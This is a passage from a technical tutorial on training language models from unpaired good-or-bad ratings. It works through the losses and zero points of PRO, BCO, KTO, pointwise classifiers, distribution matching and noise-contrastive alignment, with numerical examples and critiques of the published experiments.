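The optimizer handles one response at a time, so the scores need not come from comparisons. Guo and colleagues propose computing them directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, counting a good label as +½ and a bad one as −½, then subtracting the average label for the prompt. In the running example, A beats a random opponent 65% of the time, so comparisons give s(A) = 0.15 and s(B) = −0.15. The thumbs-up rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, which average 65%, so the labels give the same scores. With β = 1, both kinds of data lead to the correct policy of 0.8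 for A and 0.2 for B.

That agreement is a coincidence. On the hard prompt, where both rewards are 3 lower, raters still prefer A to B 80% of the time, but the thumbs-up rates are about 17% and 5%. The scores from thumbs shrink to ±0.06, and A gets a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.8. Thumbs ratings can replace comparisons in this loss, but in general they don't measure the same thing. Subtracting the prompt's average label also requires several rated responses. With only one, the average is the label itself and the score is zero, so a log of single ratings would need a baseline from other prompts, which brings back the problem of the prompt-dependent offset.

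The regularizer doesn't use labels, so it can cover responses that nobody has rated. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO lets the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall because it computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs. They prove that if the regularizer covers every response and an optimum exists, the ratio π*/π_ref is the same for all unrated responses, higher for responses with positive scores, and lower for those with negative scores. The absolute probabilities can therefore no longer drift.

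Covering every response is impossible in practice, so PRO groups all unrated responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the rated responses, so computing it takes no extra sampling. Unless the rated responses are very short, their total probability is usually tiny, which keeps the implicit reward of the hyper response close to zero. Comparing a rated response with the hyper response therefore adds a restraint of about log cosh(r_θ/2), as in the BCE loss. PRO starts from a paired loss and ends up close to pointwise classification, with an adjustable weight on the restraint. An optimum is guaranteed to exist only if that weight is large enough.

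Guo and colleagues tested PRO on good-or-bad labels made by splitting pairs. Mistral-7B trained with PRO on UltraFeedback scored 20.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with the split labels and 20.2 with the original pairs, compared with 18.4 for DPO. Splitting the pairs did not lower PRO's score, but every prompt still had one good and one bad response. The scores are also each method's best over several values of β.

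A harder test removed 99% of the good responses from Anthropic-HH. With the restraint weight at 2.5, PRO produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens, and an AI judge rated its answers better than the dataset's preferred responses only 5.6% of the time. Raising the weight to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% reached on the full data. KTO reached 22.6% with the β that had worked best on the full data. When most responses are labeled bad, the strength of the restraint can evidently matter more than the amount of data.

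### Classifiers and paired fitting in separate reward models

The same choice arises when developers train a separate reward model, a network that scores responses and whose scores don't depend on any policy's probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that this loss has the same form as DPO, with the network's score in place of the implicit reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the scores can likewise shift by a constant on each prompt without changing the loss.

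Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose an alternative in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They train an ordinary classifier to recognise winners and losers one at a time, and use its logit as the reward. They argue that choosing the best of several answers requires only the correct order, which they call order consistency. If a classifier labels the winner good and the loser bad, it has ordered the pair correctly, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the error rate on winners plus the error rate on losers. Sun and colleagues state this inequality for rates of agreement, where it gives no such guarantee, but it is valid for errors. Like the BCO theorem, it bounds a mistake about a pair by a sum of mistakes about single responses.

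They also relate the classifier's logit to the Bradley–Terry reward. An ideal classifier learns each response's chance of winning against a random opponent, which is Guo and colleagues' s(y) plus a half. Writing r(y) for the true reward, Sun and colleagues prove that

logit of P(y wins) ≥ r(y) − C, where C = log(average of exp r(y′) over opponents y′)

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average. If the opponents come from the reference model and β = 1, then C equals log Z(x), so the right-hand side is the implicit reward at the optimal policy. In the running example, the logits are 0.619 and −0.619, while the optimal implicit rewards are 0.470 and −0.916. The logits are in the same order as the rewards, but they differ by 1.238 instead of 1.386. The order is always right among responses that face the same opponents, because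 a response's chance of winning rises with its reward.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using three base models from 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. They trained small reward models on fixed numerical summaries of the responses, and used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their results fell less as the labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model produced the labels, with simulated errors in 5% to 38% of them, and also judged the results, so the experiments don't show how either method handles the biases of real users. The labels also came from comparisons, which gave the classifier a winner and a loser from every pair.

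This advantage does not necessarily carry over to a language model that serves as its own classifier. Picking the best of 500 answers uses only the order of the scores, but in a policy the size of the differences between scores determines how often the model writes each response. A separate reward model can also give every response to an easy prompt a high score, which no policy can do.

Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. In DPO, however, a comparison across prompts would leave β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) in the reward difference, so the partition function would no longer cancel, even with paired data.

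## The reward shift and the choice of zero point

Without an offset, the pointwise classifier puts the boundary between good and bad at zero, the reward of a response whose probability has not changed since training began, though nothing in the labels makes zero the right boundary. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) moves the boundary by subtracting a reward shift δ from every implicit reward before classifying it. The shift is the pointwise model's offset with its sign reversed, so a negative δ raises the predicted probability that a response is good.

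### The midpoint of a pair

The BCE loss bounds the DPO loss whatever the value of δ, so Jung and colleagues look for the δ that makes the bound tightest. After the shift, the error term between the two losses is

e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ)

Raising δ increases the first part and reduces the second, while their product stays at e^(r_l − r_w). Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting −(r_w − δ) equal to r_l − δ gives

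δ = (r_w + r_l)/2

The best shift for one pair is therefore the midpoint of its two rewards. The gap between the losses depends on δ only through the error term, so the midpoint also gives the lowest BCE loss. For the rewards −1 and −3, the midpoint is −2 and the shifted rewards are 1 and −1. The shift reduces the error term from 2.768 to 0.736 and the BCE loss from 1.362 to 0.627, while the DPO loss stays at 0.127.

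When the reward shift is the midpoint of a pair's two rewards, the BCE loss is twice the DPO loss with half the β. A classifier that used a separate midpoint for each pair would therefore be a paired method. It would no longer penalise equal changes in both rewards, and it would need both rewards from each pair, which unpaired data do not provide.

### BCO's estimate and its loss

Jung and colleagues therefore take the midpoint of two group averages:

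δ = ½ (average of r_θ over good examples + average of r_θ over bad examples)

The full loss in the version published at the ACL conference in 2025 is

L_BCO = average over good examples of −log σ(r_θ(x, y) − δ) + average over bad examples of −log σ(−(r_θ(x, y) − δ))

A single batch gives a noisy estimate of δ, so the method uses an exponential moving average. After each batch, it replaces δ with ρδ + (1 − ρ)m, where m is the new batch's midpoint and ρ is between 0 and 1. A higher ρ makes δ steadier but increases its lag. If ρ = 0.9 and the true midpoint falls by 0.01 per step, δ settles 0.09 above it.

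In the running example, the implicit rewards at the optimal policy average −0.063 over good ratings and −0.520 over bad ones, so the estimate is δ = −0.292, close to the exact value of −0.297. If training treats δ as a constant when computing gradients, it gives A a probability of about 0.799, compared with 0.8 under the optimal policy and 0.76 under BCE without a shift.

However, the midpoint rule is exact only for a single pair. An average is sensitive to extreme values, and long responses can have extreme implicit rewards because the reward sums log-ratios over all tokens. Suppose four good responses have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and four bad ones have −1 each. The estimate gives δ = 1, which puts three of the good responses on the boundary. The BCE loss is then 0.647, higher than the 0.548 with no shift.

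The published formula gives the two labels equal influence on δ, regardless of how many examples each has. In Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, δ is instead the moving average of all implicit rewards, so the more common label has more influence. If the good examples average 1, the bad ones average −1 and only 10% of examples are good, this δ is −0.8 instead of 0. A typical bad example then has a logit of −0.2, and training keeps pushing it down with a weight of 0.45β. A typical good example has a logit of 1.8 and a weight of only 0.14β. Hugging Face lists no option for setting δ.

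Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, tested a remedy: keeping a separate moving average of the reward for each label and using the midpoint of the two as the zero point. They were adapting a model to one user, with that user's past writing as the good examples and other people's writing as the bad ones. When the bad examples outnumbered the good ones by 1.5 to 1 and the user had written little, training with a single joint average did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Separate averages largely removed this sensitivity, and the choice mattered less when there was enough writing from the user. Ma and colleagues attribute the joint average to BCO, although the formula they quote for BCO gives each label half the weight. Their loss also corrects for good writing among the supposedly bad examples, so the result applies only indirectly to plain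 BCO.

### One shift for all prompts

BCO uses the same δ for every prompt, which limits how far it can tighten the bound. Suppose the good and bad responses have rewards of 0 and −2 on one prompt, and −4 and −6 on another. The good responses average −2 and the bad ones −4, so δ = −3.

| Prompt | Good and bad rewards | BCE, δ = 0 | BCE, δ = −3 | BCE, own midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, −2 | 0.820 | 1.362 | 0.627 |
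| Second | −4, −6 | 4.021 | 1.362 | 0.627 |
| Average | | 2.420 | 1.362 | 0.627 |

The shared shift greatly reduces the average loss but raises the loss on the first prompt. No other shared shift gives a lower average loss, because the good and bad rewards are symmetric around −3. Separate shifts of −1 and −5 for the two prompts would reduce both losses to 0.627.

The remaining loss also distorts training. On the first prompt, the shifted rewards are 3 and 1, so the classifier labels both responses good. Training then pushes the bad response down with a weight of 0.731β but pushes the good one up with a weight of only 0.047β. On the second prompt, the classifier labels both responses bad, and the weights are swapped. Much of the training therefore brings the two prompts' rewards to the same level, although the model already ranks both pairs correctly. With a separate midpoint for each prompt,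 all four weights would be 0.269β.

A learned V(x) or anchor can give each prompt its own zero point. BCO's rule can't do this when the log has only one rating per prompt, because computing a prompt's midpoint takes at least one good and one bad response to that prompt.

### Why the average reward falls

The best zero point also moves during training. To see why, take the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model and turn the ratio inside the logarithm upside down:

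Σ_y π_ref(y|x) β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log[π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The average therefore starts at zero and turns negative as the policy moves away from the reference model, reaching −0.223 at the optimal policy of the running example. The alignment objective penalises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses and equals 0.193 in the same example.

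The identity holds for each prompt separately, so rewards tend to fall further on prompts where training has changed the policy more. This is one way two prompts can end up with different reward levels, as in the table. With β = 0.1, average rewards of −1 and −5 over the reference model's responses correspond to KL divergences of 10 and 50.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used the identity to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average reward has to fall as the policy changes. The paper tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When the reference model had been fine-tuned first, the rewards of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell during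 DPO, while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the preferred responses kept positive rewards.

The fall in logged rewards therefore depends on how closely the logged responses resemble the reference model's own output. Jung and colleagues treat the average over good and bad training responses as an approximation to the average over reference samples. This approximation is loose in their experiments because they fine-tuned the reference model only on the preferred responses. BCO doesn't rely on it, because its δ follows the logged rewards whether they rise or fall.

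### KTO's reference point

KTO takes its zero point from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With β included in the implicit reward, its loss for one example is

- good: λ_D [1 − σ(r_θ(x, y) − z_ref)]
- bad: λ_U [1 − σ(z_ref − r_θ(x, y))]

where λ_D and λ_U set the weight of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the current model might give. The reference point is then the policy's average implicit reward on its own responses, which is β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

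Sampling responses from the policy during training is slow, so KTO estimates this average from the batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

z_ref = max(0, average of r_θ(x_i, y_(i+1)))

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched pairs because the responses in them are often chosen as clearly good or bad examples and so have unusually large rewards. But the mismatched pairs require an extra pass through the model. BCO doesn't need this pass because it uses the matched rewards, which it has already computed for the loss.

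In the running example, these ways of choosing a zero point give different values at the optimal policy:

| Zero point | Value |
|---|---|
| Plain BCE | 0 |
| KTO's intended z_ref, β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | 0.193 |
| Average over reference samples, −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | −0.223 |
| BCO's δ | −0.292 |
| Exact, with equal weight on good and bad ratings | −0.297 |

Jung and colleagues argue that clipping z_ref at zero obstructs training. KTO pushes the rewards of good responses above z_ref and those of bad ones below it, which keeps the average reward near z_ref. That average has to fall for the policy to move away from the reference model, but z_ref can't go below zero. Clipping is correct for estimating a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The problem is using the KL divergence as the boundary for logged responses, whose rewards often fall while the rewards of the policy's own responses rise.

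A misplaced boundary does more harm in KTO than in BCE because of KTO's gradient weight, which is βσ(z)σ(−z) when λ is 1 and z is the reward minus z_ref. For the pair with rewards −4 and −6, a z_ref of zero gives weights of 0.018β for the good response and 0.002β for the bad one, so the pair has almost no effect on training. BCE with the same zero point raises the good response's reward with a weight of 0.982β. If z_ref could fall to the midpoint of −5, KTO would give both responses a weight of 0.197β.

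*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a variant of KTO that sets the zero point, z_ref, to the average implicit reward of the preferred responses in the current batch. If training raises or lowers all of these rewards together, z_ref moves with them. This is meant to stop rewards from growing without limit, and it also lets z_ref become negative. However, a preferred response with average reward is then exactly at the zero point, so training continues to push it up with KTO's maximum weight of 0.25β.

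### What BCO's training runs showed

Jung and colleagues tracked the error term while training a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. BCO, which differed from plain BCE only in δ, had a smaller error term. This confirms that one shared δ can tighten the bound on real data. It is weaker evidence of better answers, because BCO sets δ to reduce the error term.

They also used log-ratios to estimate how far each method had moved from the reference model. BCO and DPO reached similar, relatively high KL divergences, while KTO and BCE levelled off at lower ones. That fits the idea that a boundary fixed at zero pulls rewards back toward their starting level. But if the estimate comes from training responses, it rises whenever those responses become less likely, even if the model does not improve. Methods whose zero point can follow falling rewards will therefore tend to have higher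 estimates.

When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a dataset of synthetic multi-turn conversations, z_ref fell to zero early and stayed there. After that, KTO differed from BCE only in the sigmoid factor of its gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted this for models already fine-tuned on the responses that KTO treats as good. They reasoned that training such a model with KTO mostly spreads probability away from bad responses, which changes the model little overall. They suggested setting z_ref to zero in that case to save computation. Both groups expect z_ref to reach zero, but they disagree on whether this is harmful.

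The average length of the generated responses, in tokens, followed the same grouping:

| Model | Dataset | DPO | BCO | KTO | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 326 | 333 | 298 | 283 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Capybara | 387 | 417 | 323 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | UltraFeedback | 325 | 337 | 317 | 310 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capybara | 375 | 398 | 345 | 331 |

BCO produced the longest responses in every case, 9% to 29% longer than those of BCE. Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in proportion to measured performance. GPT-4o judged performance and was instructed to ignore length, but language-model judges are known to favour long answers. Some of the gain from the shift may therefore come from longer answers.

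The learning rate also weakens the comparison with KTO. Every method used 5 × 10⁻⁷ on these two datasets, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. KTO may have stayed close to the reference model partly because its learning rate was too low. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between BCE and BCO, whose losses differ only in δ.

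The settings for HelpSteer2 raise another doubt. Bad examples outnumbered good ones there, and Jung and colleagues report correcting the imbalance for KTO by setting λ_U to 1.58. But λ_U multiplies the loss on bad examples, so this value would give them about 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Jung and colleagues may have meant that they set λ_D to 1.58, which would have balanced the two sides. If they did use 1.58 for λ_U in training, KTO was at a disadvantage on this dataset.

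### The case for KTO's saturation

The shrinking gradient that Jung and colleagues criticise can also help when some labels are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient approaches zero as its reward moves far from z_ref in either direction, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

Suppose users rate one kind of poor answer many times, and 5% of the ratings are accidental thumbs-ups. At a logit of −4, BCE gives each mistaken label a weight of 0.982β and each correct one only 0.018β. The net effect is to raise the answer's probability, even though the correct labels are 19 times as common. BCE settles at a logit of −2.94, where the predicted thumbs-up rate is 5%. KTO gives both labels the same weight at any given logit, so the majority always determines the direction and the answer's probability keeps falling.

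The same property makes KTO less suitable when the minority labels reflect real preferences. If 60% of users like one answer and 80% like another, KTO keeps pushing both logits up, because the labels don't balance at any finite value. BCE has a target logit for each, 0.41 for the first and 1.39 for the second. Saturation can also cause KTO to ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest lowering β and making more passes through the data.

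They also tested both parts of KTO's design by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Log-sigmoid instead of sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 |
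| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm turns KTO's loss into the BCE loss with KTO's reference point, and this change hurt performance far more than removing the reference point did. This is direct evidence that the log-sigmoid is not always the better choice. But the log-sigmoid version kept KTO's z_ref, which can't go below zero even when rewards do, and BCE gives its largest weights to good responses that fall below the boundary. The test therefore doesn't show how a log-sigmoid loss with BCO's δ would have performed on the same model and data.

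## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The reward shift moves the boundary between good and bad by the same amount on every prompt, so it can't correct a log in which the two labels come from different kinds of prompt. Such logs are likely in practice. If a chat model writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-ups will mostly be for writing and its thumbs-downs mostly for code. The first version of the BCO paper, which Jung and colleagues released in April 2024, addressed this with distribution matching. This method reweights the bad examples so that they appear to come from the same mix of prompts as the good ones.

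### Where the bound breaks

Suppose a log contains 1,000 good and 1,000 bad labels. Writing prompts account for 80% of the good labels and 30% of the bad ones, and coding prompts account for the rest.

On paired data, the BCE loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and its averages over preferred and dispreferred responses cover the same prompts. Applying the bound to single ratings means replacing these with averages over the good and bad examples. This replacement fails here because the two sets of examples come from different mixes of prompts. In this log, writing prompts supply 80% of the good examples but only 30% of the bad ones.

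For example, suppose every good response has a reward of 0, while bad responses have a reward of 3 on writing prompts and −3 on coding prompts. The model then ranks every writing pair wrongly and every coding pair correctly. On pairs with the prompt mix of the good labels, the DPO loss is 2.449. The BCE loss on the log is 1.642, because writing prompts account for 80% of those pairs but only 30% of the bad responses in the log.

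Mismatched prompts also let the classifier reduce its loss by learning which topics have more good labels. Suppose it gives every logged writing response a reward of 0.981 and every logged coding response −1.253, the values that best fit the share of good labels on each topic. The BCE loss falls from 1.386 to 1.121, but good and bad responses to the same prompt still get equal rewards, so the DPO loss stays at 0.693.

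A policy can do this because the logged answers are only a tiny share of what it might write. At the start of training, every example has a weight of 0.5β. The net effect is to raise the probability of logged writing answers and lower that of logged coding answers, each with a total weight of 0.25β, whether the individual answers are good or bad.

### Reweighting the bad examples

Write p₊(x) for the distribution of prompts among the good examples and p₋(x) for their distribution among the bad ones. To correct the second average, Jung and colleagues multiply the loss on each bad example by the density ratio

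w(x) = p₊(x) / p₋(x)

If g(x) is the average loss on bad responses to prompt x, then

Σ_x p₋(x) w(x) g(x) = Σ_x p₋(x) · [p₊(x)/p₋(x)] · g(x) = Σ_x p₊(x) g(x)

The weighted average over the bad examples now equals the average they would have had with the good examples' prompts. The corrected loss is

L = average over good examples of −log σ(r_θ(x, y) − δ) + average over bad examples of −w(x) log σ(−(r_θ(x, y) − δ))

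It bounds the DPO loss again, for pairs whose prompts follow p₊.

| Topic | Good labels | Bad labels | Weight | Bad labels after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 300 | 2.67 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 700 | 0.29 | 200 |

In the example where the bound failed, weighting raises the BCE loss from 1.642 to 3.142, which is above the DPO loss of 2.449. The topic shortcut also stops working, because each topic now has equal total weight on good and bad labels. A classifier that uses only the topic can do no better than a loss of 1.386, which it gets by assigning a reward of zero for every topic.

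Weighting makes the average over bad examples noisier, because a few examples count for much more than the rest. A common measure of this is the effective number of examples, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 457, so 1,000 bad labels give roughly the precision of 457 equally weighted ones.

The reward shift, δ, should use the same weights. Suppose the good and bad responses have rewards of 1 and −1 on writing, and −3 and −5 on coding. The good examples average 0.2. The bad ones average −3.8 without weights, which gives a δ of −1.8 and a weighted BCE loss of 1.285. With weights, they average −1.8, so δ is −0.8 and the loss falls to 1.065.

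### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows p₊ and p₋ for real prompts, and nearly every prompt in a log is unique. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio with a second classifier, separate from the language model. Its input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and its output f(x) is the probability that the prompt comes from the good set. With n₊ good and n₋ bad examples, Bayes' rule gives

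f(x)/(1 − f(x)) = (n₊/n₋) · p₊(x)/p₋(x)

If the two sets are the same size, the classifier's odds equal the density ratio. In the example, 800 of the 1,100 writing labels are good, so f = 0.727 and the odds are 2.67. For coding, 200 of the 900 labels are good, so the odds are 0.29. Odds magnify errors in a probability, so if the classifier predicts 0.95 when the correct value is 0.90, the weight is 19 instead of 9.

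The April 2024 version assumes equal numbers of good and bad labels. With unequal numbers, the odds must be multiplied by n₋/n₊, unless the classifier's training set is balanced. If only 10% of labels are good, the uncorrected odds are a ninth of the true ratio, and the average weight on bad examples is 1/9 instead of 1. Whether this does harm depends on how training combines the examples. If it averages the good and bad losses separately, as BCO's formula does, the bad examples get only a ninth of the total weight of the good ones. If it sums the loss over all examples, the uncorrected odds give the two groups equal total weight, as the bound requires.

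The method also assumes that the embedding captures every difference between prompts that affects the labels. Suppose 500 of the 700 bad coding labels are for hard problems, which have no good labels, and the other 200 are for easy problems, which have all 200 good labels. The correct weights for the bad labels are 0 on hard problems and 1 on easy ones. A classifier that can detect only that a prompt is about coding gives both a weight of 0.29. The bad labels then have a total weight of 143 instead of 0 on hard problems, and 57 instead of 200 on easy ones. The language model can again reduce its loss by learning which problems are hard.

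A classifier that distinguishes prompts too finely is useless. When each prompt has a single rating, a classifier that memorised the log would give every prompt with a bad response a zero probability of a good label. Those prompts would then get a weight of zero, which would remove all the bad examples. Distribution matching works only if the classifier puts similar prompts into groups that contain both labels.

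Even a perfect density ratio corrects only the mix of prompts. If users rate code only when it fails badly, the bad coding answers in the log are worse than typical bad coding answers, and no weight based on the prompt alone can correct for that.

### Matching as an offset

Weighting the bad examples also does part of the work of the missing constant β log Z(x). Suppose again that users give a thumbs-up with probability σ(r), so that the odds of a thumbs-up are e^r. After matching, the bad labels on each prompt have the same total weight as the good ones. The weight of a bad example relative to a good one is therefore o(x), the ratio of good to bad labels on that prompt. This divides the odds by o(x) and lowers the correct logit by log o(x), so the exact offset becomes

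c(x) = β log Z(x) − log o(x)

The next table applies this to the two-response prompts from earlier sections, with β = 1 and both responses rated equally often.

| Prompt | Thumbs-up rates | β log Z(x) | log o(x) | Offset after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80%, 50% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Both good | 80%, 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Both bad | 20%, 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Hard prompt | 17%, 5% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.04 |

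Without matching, the exact offsets range from −2.08 to 1.39, and no single reward shift is close to all of them. With matching, they range from 0 to 0.30. Z(x) and o(x) are similar because, at β = 1, Z(x) is the average of the odds over the reference model's responses, while o(x) is the odds implied by the average thumbs-up rate. They differ only when some responses to a prompt are better than others.

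Matching also makes the offset depend less on how users grade. On the hard prompt, users who judge by what one can reasonably expect give thumbs-ups 62% and 29% of the time. This changes the exact offset from −2.08 to 0 without matching, but only from 0.04 to 0.20 with matching.

These figures are a best case because they use the true ratio of labels for each prompt. An embedding classifier can only estimate that ratio from similar prompts. The remaining offset also grows as β shrinks, except when all the responses to a prompt are equally good, where it stays at zero. In the running example, the offset is 0.70 at β = 0.1.

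### Prompts with only one kind of label

If a kind of prompt appears only with bad labels, p₊(x) is zero and so is the weight. Exact matching therefore drops every complaint about a task at which the model always fails, even though these may be the most important complaints in the log. These examples contribute nothing to the bound, because a paired loss needs a good response to compare them with. Keeping them may not help, since training can only make the logged answers less likely, and the probability it removes may go to other answers that are just as bad.

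The correction fails for prompts that appear only with good labels. The identity behind it requires p₋(x) to be positive wherever p₊(x) is. For these prompts, the density ratio is infinite and there are no bad examples to weight, so training can still make all their logged answers more likely.

Weighting only the bad examples gives the training data the same mix of prompts as the good labels, which favours tasks the model already does well. In the writing and coding log, the total weight of the bad coding answers falls from 700 to 200. One could instead weight the good examples by p₋(x)/p₊(x), which is 0.375 for writing and 3.5 for coding, or weight both sets to match their combined mix of prompts.

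| Examples weighted | Writing and coding mix | Effective share, good | Effective share, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad only | 80%, 20% | 100% | 46% |
| Good only | 30%, 70% | 39% | 100% |
| Both | 55%, 45% | 72% | 77% |

All three give the good and bad examples the same mix of prompts, so each yields a valid bound, but for a different mix. Weighting the good examples concentrates training on the model's weak area but relies heavily on 200 good coding answers. Weighting both sets spreads the loss of precision more evenly.

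### Label balance in the published version

The version published at ACL 2025 dropped distribution matching, and its abstract names only the reward shift as an addition to the classifier. Its experiments therefore do not show how much matching helps. The derivation still replaces averages over pairs with averages over separate good and bad datasets, which is valid only if the prompts match. The limitations section does not mention mismatched prompts. The replacement is valid for UltraFeedback and Capybara, because both datasets supply a preferred and a dispreferred response for every prompt.

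HelpSteer2's good and bad examples are less evenly matched by prompt. The dataset has two answers per prompt, and Jung and colleagues kept the 7,221 prompts whose answers had different helpfulness scores. They labeled an answer good only if it had the highest possible score, so no prompt could have two good answers. Since 38.65% of the 14,442 answers were good, about 77% of the prompts must have had one good and one bad answer, and the other 23% two bad ones. About 37% of the bad answers therefore came from prompts with no good answer.

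Jung and colleagues repeated good examples (oversampling) because they thought training could become unstable if the loss on good examples was smaller in scale. Oversampling equalises the total weights, but the bad examples still include prompts that the good ones lack. Exact matching would give these bad examples no weight and multiply the weights of the other bad examples by 1.59. DPO could learn from such prompts which of two bad answers was better, while BCO trained the model to make both less likely. Repetition also adds no new information. Over seven passes through the data, training used each good answer about 11 times on average.

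Distribution matching is still available in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. In version 1.12, the BCO trainer is in an experimental part of the library. Matching is off unless the user supplies a function that computes prompt embeddings, and Hugging Face recommends matching when the prompts in the two sets "differ a lot". By default, TRL samples 1,024 prompts for the density-ratio classifier and keeps the estimated ratio between 0.5 and 10.

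These limits make the result less sensitive to classifier errors, but they also make the match inexact. In the writing and coding example, the weight on bad coding answers rises from 0.29 to 0.5, so they count as 350 examples against 200 good ones. At the start of training, the net push against logged coding answers is 0.075β, compared with 0.25β without matching and zero with exact weights. The effective number of bad examples rises from 457 to about 573. Prompts that appear only with bad labels keep half their original weight instead of disappearing from training.

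## Noise-contrastive losses: comparing responses with reference samples

Distribution matching trains a classifier to tell which of two sets a prompt came from, and uses the classifier's odds as a density ratio. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen described in 2012, uses the same idea to learn an entire distribution. It trains a classifier to distinguish samples from an unknown distribution p from an equal number of samples from a known noise distribution q. A perfect classifier gives a sample y the probability p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)) of having come from p. Its logit is therefore log[p(y)/q(y)], and adding log q(y) gives log p(y). The classifier learns the scale of p as well as its shape, because overestimating p(y) for every y would make it attribute too many samples to p.

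In the running example, the reference model can serve as the noise and the optimal policy as the unknown distribution. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the optimal policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The probability that a response came from the optimal policy is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for B. At the optimal policy, the pointwise classifier without an offset predicts exactly these probabilities, which are correct as estimates of where a response came from but too low as thumbs-up rates.

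### The NCA loss

Chen and colleagues turn this into an alignment method, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), for responses that carry numerical scores r(x, y). Their target policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference model's responses. The reward temperature τ takes over the job that β had in the alignment objective, so β now only scales the implicit reward. Take β = 1 for the moment.

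Suppose a response comes from π* or π_ref with equal probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from π*:

P(from π* | x, y) = π*(y|x) / [π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = σ(r(x, y)/τ − log Z(x))

The model in training makes the same prediction with π_θ in place of π*, which gives σ(r_θ(x, y)). The two predictions agree if

r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y)/τ − log Z(x)

Chen and colleagues call this step absorbing Z(x) into r_θ. The optimal policy's implicit rewards equal r/τ − log Z(x) on every response, so a policy can reach this classifier's targets, unlike those of a thumbs-up classifier without an offset.

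Training minimises the cross-entropy of the source predictions:

L = −(average over π* of log σ(r_θ)) − (average over π_ref of log σ(−r_θ))

Nobody has samples from π*, but it differs from π_ref only by the factor exp(r/τ)/Z(x). Weighting reference samples by that factor gives the same average, a technique called importance sampling:

L = −average over π_ref of [(exp(r/τ)/Z(x)) log σ(r_θ) + log σ(−r_θ)]

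With K scored responses to a prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) by the mean of exp(r_j/τ) over those responses. The importance weights then become softmax weights, which are positive and sum to one:

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

L_NCA = −Σ_i [w_i log σ(r_θ(x, y_i)) + (1/K) log σ(−r_θ(x, y_i))]

Each response counts as a sample from the target policy with weight w_i and as noise with weight 1/K. For a preferred and a dispreferred response, letting τ approach zero gives weights of 1 and 0, so the loss is

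−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

Jung and colleagues print this formula without the minus signs inside the last two sigmoids. Training with their version would make both responses more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct form, which the TRL library implements as "nca_pair".

### InfoNCA and DPO

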